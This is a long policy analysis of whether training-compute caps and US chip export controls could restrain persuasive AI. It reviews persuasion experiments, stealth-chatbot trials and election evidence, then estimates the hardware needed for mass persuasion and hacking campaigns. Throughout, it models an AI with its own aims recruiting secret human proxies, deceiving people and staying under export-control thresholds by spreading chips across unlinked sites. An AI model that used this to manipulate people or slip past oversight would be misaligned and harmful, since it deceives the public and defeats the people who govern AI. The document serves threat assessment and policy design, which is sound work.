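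The cap would matter more for models that nobody has built yet. If the trend continued to 10^28 FLOP, a model trained with that much compute would be 6.4 percentage points more persuasive than one at the cap. That is far beyond the data, since the largest model in the study was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that the treaty's drafters cite, developers could match GPT-4o within the limit after about 3.3 years.

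### How a reward model made a small model more persuasive

Someone with a small model could also tune it specifically for persuasion. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 8B and 405B.

One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment in which participants had moved further than expected. This kind of training takes very little compute. At the usual rate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), fine-tuning the small model took at most about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored could do that in a few minutes. But the gain across the two models was only 0.26 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

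The other method used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's output. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each off at various points. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how far the person's opinion would move by the end of the conversation. To stop it from learning quirks of the data, they also had it predict other things, such as the person's next reply and how highly the person would rate the conversation.

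The small model then wrote 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

The reward model raised the small model's effect from 5.9pp to 9.0pp, a 51 percent increase. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 8.5pp in the same experiment without the reward model, which is not a statistically significant difference from 9.0pp. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 7.6pp to 9.8pp.

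The method helped commercial models much less, by 0.6pp on average. This may be because their extensive post-training makes them write similar replies each time, which leaves the reward model little to choose from. All 12 replies in these experiments also followed the same persuasion strategy, so the gain might be larger if the reward model could choose between strategies.

### Whether small models are enough

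Hackenburg concluded in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* that very small, publicly available models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as massive proprietary ones. If so, a cap on training compute would do almost nothing to limit AI persuasion.

The experiments support the narrower claim that a small model can become more persuasive when a much larger model picks its replies. Fine-tuning the small model did very little by itself. Nearly all of the improvement came from the reward model, a tuned version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train as the small model. Each time the participant wrote something, the reward model had to score 12 replies drafted by the small model to pick one.

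The comparison also makes the small model look more competitive than it was, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was not the most persuasive model available. In the same experiment, GPT-4.5 reached 11.4pp on its own, well ahead of the small model with its reward model.

A small reward model might work just as well, since choosing the best of 12 replies may be easier than writing a good one. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this; their methods describe only one reward model, made from GPT-4o. Their most valuable resource may also have been the tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after. Limits on compute would not prevent anyone from collecting such data, and the operator of a popular chatbot could do so cheaply.

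Later work gives some support to the idea that small models can become persuasive without help from frontier models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion weights that was trained to persuade an audience simulated by a model with 8 billion. It became more persuasive, including to simulated audiences it had not trained on, but remained much less persuasive than frontier models. The experiment had no human participants, and a model that has learned to persuade another model may not persuade a person.

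*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on 835 Americans, who read texts on ten political questions. A model with 8 billion weights, after further training on persuasive writing, changed readers' views more than GPT-4 did, and it did this without a larger model selecting its words.

This is the most direct evidence that a small model may be enough, but it has weaknesses. Participants read texts rather than talking to the model, and the study was not preregistered. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, although other studies have found it quite persuasive, so it may have been an unusually weak baseline here. The result also conflicts with the larger study, in which fine-tuning failed. Differences in the training material or the format might explain the conflict.

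Whether a small model needs a large one's help may not matter much for the MIRI treaty. The treaty exempts existing models, and anyone can already download Llama 3.1 405B, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-4o. Someone could try to build a reward model from it. The researchers' own reward model was easier to control because they made it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI could have refused them access. A company's control over its own service might therefore stop some persuaders whom a training cap would miss.

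### Newer models

Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2025, and AI has changed a lot since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports tests of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 19,145 people between August and November 2025. The models moved opinion more than campaign advertisements did. An earlier study with an older Claude model had found no significant difference between the two. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability are making models more persuasive.

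That would favor a cap on training if general ability depends mainly on compute. But newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as size, and Chen and colleagues did not estimate how much compute each one took. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, which suggests that a company's choices matter too.

Their results also cast doubt on how widely the advice to use facts applies. They gave their models the instruction that had worked best in the UK experiments, which helped Claude slightly but made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, cutting the shift in the share of people who took its side from 17 to 13 points. The AI persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) still followed this instruction.

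*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies comparing the persuasiveness of AI and people, and found that their results varied widely. No single factor, including the choice of model, reliably explained the variation, although there were few studies to compare. The model, the format and the topic together explained most of it. A trend measured in one kind of conversation may therefore not hold in another.

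### Short political chats and the persuasion route

Participants in these experiments only had to move a slider to show how much they agreed with a policy. An AI would need far more than a few points of agreement to gain power by persuasion. It would have to get people to do things for it, such as hand over money or passwords, keep its secrets, or obey it when their colleagues objected.

Averages also don't show how strongly individuals respond. An average shift of 9 points could come from many people moving slightly or from a few moving a long way. The difference matters for recruitment because an AI looking for recruits would single out the people who respond strongly.

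Participants also talked to the AI for only nine minutes, so the results are a poor guide to how persuasive an AI companion could be after months of use, when it remembers earlier conversations and has earned some trust. The best techniques might well be different. Listening first did badly in the experiments, but over a long relationship it could work better than a stream of facts, especially if a third of the facts are wrong and the person has time to check them.

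Persuasion would also be harder outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would otherwise choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI. They also suggest that human psychology may limit how far anyone's views can shift. When the study came out, AISI found little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

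The abilities that the researchers left out may depend more on training compute than the ones they measured. A fairly small model has enough knowledge and fluency to write a short argument about carbon emissions. The judgment, patience and concealment needed to work through human proxies may require a much larger model, which a training cap could still stop developers from building. Testing this would require months-long experiments on models of different sizes with the same post-training.

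## AI against expert persuaders, in the laboratory and outside it

The experiments on training compute compared AI models with one another. An AI that sought power through persuasion would also have to beat human rivals, including professional persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; later version titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared models with such professionals, and the models won every comparison until the researchers slowed them down. Several writers have since pointed out that hardly any of this persuasive power has shown up in elections or on social media.

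### Matches against debaters and canvassers

The team, most of whom had worked on the earlier UK experiments, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the researchers measured shifts in opinion as before. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

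The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7pp | 8.2pp |
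| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2pp | 5.6pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9pp | 5.9pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, and a vote on the issues | 8.3pp | 4.6pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7pp | 4.1pp |

The AI's effect was about 13 percentage points. For each conversation, debaters earned a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI, and the best persuaders in every group except the ordinary people won up to £1,000. The money made little difference. Of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's, and the best fell 4 points short.

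The coached debaters used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance.

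The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect. (An earlier version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three.) In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people may decide very differently when more money is at stake.

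Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations.

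### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore had some of the models write messages as short as the debaters' and delayed each message by about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

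Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

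The models argued about as well as the best-prepared humans when both wrote at the same pace, so their lead came from volume. A chatbot company could reduce that volume by shortening and delaying the replies of a model already in service, while a limit on training would leave the model as fast as before. The benefit would be modest, because a slowed model would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

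The setting favored the AI in some ways. The website blocked pasting and kept human persuaders from typing until their partner had replied, whereas a real campaigner can send prepared answers. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers. A friend, a doctor or an experienced politician might be more persuasive.

### Older and newer models

The six models in the study ranged from GPT-4o, which was also used in the experiments on training compute, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the AI's effect between the three attitude experiments, even though newer models were added from one to the next. The effect should have grown if persuasiveness were rising steeply with each generation. Claude Opus 4.6 did consistently perform best, so they chose it for the donation test.

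This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that gains in general ability are making models more persuasive. The studies may disagree because each team tested only a few models, which differed in more than age. Claude models led in both studies, so the developer may matter as much as the release date. Seven months is also a short time to look for a trend. On this evidence, newer models are at best somewhat more persuasive in a short written debate, and nobody has shown a jump.

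### Little sign of it in elections

Campaigns had strong reason to use persuasive AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no effect. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

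The advertising figures are weak evidence about the skill that the laboratory studies measured, because people can't argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI. Polls can also miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the spending.

Text messages are a closer match. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns gave chatbots approved material and had them text voters, sometimes to change their minds. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. By one campaign's figures, which Tadepalli cites, 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two or three people per thousand targeted. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by the 13 points seen in the laboratory, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about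 0.2 points.

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, concludes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI conversations themselves cost almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, so the total cost falls by about half at most.

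A popular chatbot already has an audience, but few of its conversations are about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September and found that 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for.

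These shares can change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information. They were much more likely to ask for help choosing in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where they may have the fewest other sources to check an answer against.

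### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to change users' minds. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without those instructions, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

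Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary between people), while one open conversation moved it about ten times as much, by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it relates to work, money and AI, which people discuss with chatbots. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had seen a mention. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

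Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because people who did get the message hardly moved either. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those who encountered one, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

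People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They used it about as much as the others during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly and often to have much effect, which would make the persuasion easier to detect. Outside auditors could look for a chatbot that suddenly gave more political answers to the same questions.

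### What these tests could miss

The absence of visible results in elections offers only limited reassurance. The hidden campaign's estimated effect on a vote was 1 percentage point, and the polls that Tadepalli cites were off by four. An effect of that size could decide a close race without being detectable in the national results. Successful foreign influence campaigns could also go unnoticed. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns reached a large real audience. But OpenAI could only report the operations it had found, and the people running a successful one would try hardest to hide it. The report also dates from 2024, when models were weaker.

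Experiments may also understate what models can do, because researchers have to follow rules that a manipulator would ignore. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments of the kind found in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters judged the model's arguments better than about 78 percent of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's arguments on the forum, where it changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of users. They used fake personas, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The project caused an outcry, and the researchers dropped it. Linch thinks the Zurich experiment is more realistic than the approved studies because an AI trying to take over would also lie.

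Lying does seem to help AI persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a model had misled them than after one had corrected them. Instructing the models to state only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to argue for one. A developer can therefore limit this kind of persuasion in a finished model, at least when a person is giving the orders, but an AI with its own aims might not follow an instruction to be accurate.

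The field experiment had limits. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, without post-training it to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month when the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study. On the other hand, people's views on the topic should be easy to shift, and payment kept participants talking. The researchers expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

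Linch considers most of this evidence and still gives more weight to the real world than to the laboratory. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an average person and an average professional at persuasion broadly defined, including building relationships, deceiving people and starting movements. That is a reasonable reading for now, because the laboratory results, though solid, come from 14-minute written debates with people paid to stay in them, and the field results show that such debates seldom happen on their own.

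### Future skill or present reach

A limit on training can stop a dangerous AI persuader only if nobody has built it yet. The dispute matters for upstream controls because it bears on whether today's AIs are already persuasive enough to be dangerous if they reach the right people.

Most of the evidence in this section suggests that current models are not persuasive enough, at least to win over a whole population. Hidden persuasion barely worked, campaign chatbots struggled to get replies, and a slowed model did no better than a well-coached human. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, defines superhuman persuasion as being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and expects that models could soon reach that level. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that they might do so without tricks, because the easiest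 way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both sides and show them true evidence that it does. Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent model would be a superhuman persuader using this method alone. An AI could gain a great deal of influence through such bargains, each of which seemed sensible to the person who accepted it.

Finding these bargains takes knowledge of people's circumstances and the ability to plan around them. This plausibly depends more on large training runs than writing a fact-filled argument does, but no experiment has tested it. More training also might not supply what the field studies found lacking, since a more capable model cannot make people bring up basic income. It might, however, make better use of the openings it gets, or become a companion that people consult about everything.

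The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. Linch has recently come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will appear before AI can fully automate AI research. If Linch is right, a training limit strict enough to prevent automated research would also hold off the most persuasive models, and the general-defense argument would be at its strongest. A limit that failed to prevent automated research would protect poorly against persuasion, because automated researchers could quickly find ways to train such models with less compute.

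The argument that AI is already persuasive enough for a takeover depends on recruitment. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that works through a few ambitious people. The field studies provide very little evidence about that because they measured average shifts among ordinary voters. A 1.7 percent reply rate is poor for a campaign that needs a majority, but if an AI texted a million people and got the same rate, 17,000 would reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 would talk for an hour or more. A popular chatbot would not need to send texts, because people already start conversations with it.

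Talking with an AI for an hour is very different from obeying it, and nobody has shown that a current model can turn a willing listener into a reliable agent. Asking someone to keep a secret or break a rule is also much riskier for the AI than mentioning basic income, because a single report could expose it. But an AI can still find recruits if nearly everyone it approaches refuses, as long as those who refuse don't report it. If current models can recruit people this way, useful controls will have to act on models already in use, through the companies that operate them or the chips they run on.

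## US chip controls and the hardware a persuasion campaign needs

A model needs hardware every time it writes a reply, so limits on chips could in principle restrain a persuasive AI even after it has been built. The best-known limits in force are US export controls, which aim to keep China and several other countries from getting enough advanced chips to train and run leading models. These controls still leave enough chips available for a persuasion campaign. By a rough calculation, a model running on 16 H100s could hold a million short conversations in about a day. Hacking and weapons design may not need much more, so low compute needs alone do not distinguish persuasion from them.

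### Selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides who may export advanced AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a series of expanding controls since October 2022. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, by the Congressional Research Service (2026), traces the controls partly to concern about how AI chips could help US adversaries and their armed forces.

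In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. Exporters may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test every shipment. The buyer must also keep unauthorized users from renting the chips. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse sales of faster chips.

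Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. A House committee released records of licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by mid-November.

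Congress may soon tighten the rules by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are one generation ahead of the H200. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on December 4 that leaders of both houses had agreed to add the ban to the annual defense bill.

The January rule's stated purpose is to maintain American technological superiority. This differs from preventing an AI takeover, since a country can stay ahead of its rivals while its own models become more dangerous. The controls do not limit what an American company may train or run in the United States.

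### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which held that providing computing power over a network fell outside export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed that view in 2014.

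A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it takes on such a customer later, and it has 90 days to get one if it already had such customers.

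The rule separately requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Exporters can still supply American companies in those countries without a license if they file reports.

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The MIRI treaty is stricter. It would cap the training of any model at 10^24 operations, which 750 H100s could perform in 51 days if each ran at 30 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

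The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. A company might therefore stay under it by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. This arrangement would be awkward for training, where the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would suit a persuasion campaign because each conversation can run on its own small group of chips.

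The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. The rule itself states the broader aim of keeping companies in these countries from training or running advanced models that could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks, or spread "weaponized disinformation." The agency evidently had persuasion in mind as well as hacking and weapons, though as the work of hostile governments rather than of an AI with its own goals.

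The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which select what people see on shopping sites and social media, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes sense if the concern is military models, but an AI trying to gain power by persuasion needs an audience. A recommender system on a popular site has one and, although it cannot argue with anyone, can control whose arguments people see.

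### Simulated campaigns on old chips

In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper, Puri (2026) argues that policies built around large amounts of compute miss a growing danger from small models, defined as those with fewer than 30 billion weights.

Part of the argument is that small models are improving quickly. Puri averaged the scores of more than 5,000 downloadable models on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

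That rate applies to only one score, which is modest given that the best model on the list reached 52 percent. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests. The tests also did not measure persuasion, so the trend is not direct evidence of how fast small models are becoming more persuasive.

Puri then estimated the hardware needed for four kinds of harmful campaign. Real cases set the scale for most of them.

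| Campaign | Real case | What the AI had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation posts | A network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 short posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fraudulent emails | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images for extortion | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
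| Phone calls in a cloned voice | Voice scams reported in 2023 | A spoken answer within 1 to 2 seconds |

For each kind of output, Puri ran small models on a V100, an old Nvidia data-center chip, and measured both the operations they performed and the data they moved in and out of memory, since either can slow a model down. Puri repeated the estimates with different model sizes, message lengths and deadlines, then extended the range by a factor of ten at each end to allow for overheads and efficiencies the simulation left out.

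Ten V100s, which together are about as fast as one H100, would exceed the highest estimate of the hardware any campaign needs. Puri notes that ten V100s would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay and that US export controls do not cover them. Many campaigns could run on one high-end Apple desktop.

### Limits of the simulations

Puri estimated what it takes to produce the material but did not test whether it would work on anyone. In the email simulation, the attacker already has access to the company's accounts. The botnet simulation leaves out the work of creating 13,000 accounts and keeping them open. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for these campaigns.

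Some of the evidence that small models are good enough is indirect. Puri cites studies in which Claude 3.5 wrote fraudulent emails as persuasive as those of human experts and outdid paid human persuaders. Claude 3.5 is not on Puri's list of small models, but Puri reasons that several small models have since overtaken it on a public ranking where users vote for the answers they prefer. A higher ranking may not mean that they can match Claude 3.5 at fraud or persuasion.

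The simulations also cover fraud and propaganda by people, and none involves an AI trying to take over. The botnet comes closest to political persuasion, but it only published short posts, without answering objections or retaining information about individual readers.

### Why governments can't simply lower the threshold

Governments could respond by controlling much smaller amounts of compute, but this would also restrict many legitimate users. Puri estimated that five ordinary jobs, including a protein study, a day of call-center transcription and training a recommender system, each need more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

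This seems too strong for the smaller jobs. A language model performs about two operations per weight for every token it writes. The smallest version of the botnet, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a model with 2 billion weights, therefore needs about 10^16 FLOP, while Puri's figure for the call center is at most 10^14. The larger jobs support the argument. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, and training the recommender took up to 10^19. The largest version of the botnet needs about 6 × 10^17, so a limit low enough to stop it would also stop a good deal of research.

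One could reply that compute controls would at least keep campaigns small. Puri accepts this for threats such as mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more computing directly means more harm. For propaganda, Puri distinguishes scale from impact, noting that the Brexit botnet was small but many think it influenced the vote. Puri doesn't estimate how many votes the botnet changed, which weakens the example. The reply should also be tested against a campaign of conversations rather than 100,000 short posts, because the persuasion experiments found that conversations persuaded people more than a single message did.

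### The compute for a million conversations

A conversation takes more compute than a post, especially if the AI drafts several replies and a second model picks the best, as in the reward-model experiment. Neither Puri nor the researchers who ran that experiment worked out what a million such conversations would take. The following estimate is a new calculation from round numbers:

*operations* = 2 × *active parameters* × *tokens* × *candidate replies* × *conversations*

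Active parameters are the weights a model uses to produce each token, which may be all of its weights or only a fraction, depending on the model. The tokens here are the ones the AI writes in one conversation.

Take a model with 8 billion active parameters that writes seven replies of 300 tokens, or 2,100 tokens in all, and drafts 12 candidates for each reply. A million conversations would need

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 2,100 × 12 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations.

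Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored, can together perform 4.8 × 10^15 operations per second if each runs at 30 percent of its 10^15 peak. They would finish in about 23 hours.

Choosing among the drafts takes much longer than writing them. If the judge has 100 billion active parameters and processes each draft once, scoring adds about 5 × 10^21 operations, or 12 days, bringing the total to 13 days. The judge would account for more than 90 percent of the computing, so a campaign could do without most of its hardware if a smaller judge worked as well.

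An AI companion writes far more than this over months of use. Nine replies of 300 tokens every day for a year come to about a million tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10^23 operations to write that much to each of a million people, with a single draft per reply. The 16 chips would take about 1.3 years to do this, so they could nearly keep up with a million people in real time.

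| Campaign | Operations | 16 H100s | 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million conversations, one draft per reply, 8 billion parameters | 3 × 10^19 | 2 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| The same with 12 drafts per reply | 4 × 10^20 | 1 day | 30 minutes |
| The same with a judge of 100 billion parameters | 5 × 10^21 | 13 days | 7 hours |
| A million relationships of a million tokens, 100 billion parameters | 2 × 10^23 | 1.3 years | 10 days |
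| A hundred million such relationships | 2 × 10^25 | 130 years | 2.8 years |

The last column shows what a Chinese company could do with rented chips while staying at about the limit set by the November rule.

Several of these assumptions favor the campaign. The formula leaves out the compute needed to read the other person's messages. A judge that reread the whole conversation each time, instead of storing its earlier work, would need about four times as much compute. Chips that write text also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which could push their speed well below 30 percent of their maximum. Even if these factors together made the conversations ten times slower, 16 chips running the large judge would still complete a million conversations in a little over four months.

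The cost of renting chips would not stop such a campaign either. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 H100s for 13 days would cost about $15,000, or 1.5 cents for each of a million conversations. Reaching people would cost far more. One campaign got a 1.7 percent reply rate to its text messages. At that rate, getting a million people to reply would mean texting about 59 million.

### Where hardware limits begin to bind

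Hardware begins to matter when a large model has to maintain long relationships with a large share of a country's people. A hundred million year-long relationships would need more than 2,000 H100s under steady load at the assumed speed, and considerably more at peak hours. A cluster that size is big enough for inspectors to find and well above the threshold in the November rule. Drafting 12 replies each time would multiply the need by 12, not counting the compute a judge would use to score them.

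Memory can be an obstacle even when speed is not. A model with 100 billion active parameters may have a trillion parameters in total, all of which must be held in memory. Stored at one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves little room for keeping track of thousands of simultaneous conversations. Storing each parameter in fewer bits would help, but it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

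Hardware would hardly limit an AI that worked through a few ambitious people instead. A thousand relationships of a million tokens each would take the same 16 chips about 12 hours of computing, spread over a year. Planning might take more. If choosing and steering those thousand people required a model ten times larger, which reasoned privately for 100 tokens for every token it wrote, the total computation would rise a thousandfold and occupy the 16 chips for 1.3 years. The model would also probably not fit in their memory. Chip limits could therefore slow a small conspiracy that needed an extremely capable strategist, but would barely affect one that a current chatbot could run.

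Even then, export controls would apply only if the chips were in a restricted country or served a restricted company. They would not affect an American model that had begun to pursue its own aims on its developer's servers.

### Hacking and weapons

Computer intrusions involve long chains of actions in which a model reads far more than it writes. Suppose that one attempt uses 100 million tokens, a hundred times as many as the year-long relationship. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, it would need

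2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 operations,

which is about 70 minutes of work for the 16 H100s. A single attempt could not keep all of them busy, but they could share out roughly 20 attempts a day. Ten thousand attempts would need as much compute as a million year-long relationships. If each took ten times as many tokens, the chips could still manage two a day.

By this estimate, a serious attempt to hack a few important targets takes less compute than persuading a population. Chip limits would slow a hacking campaign mainly if it required attacking very many targets or running the model for a very long time on each. Hacking and persuasion probably differ more in the model quality they need than in running time, since a weak model is a bigger handicap in a long intrusion than in a short conversation.

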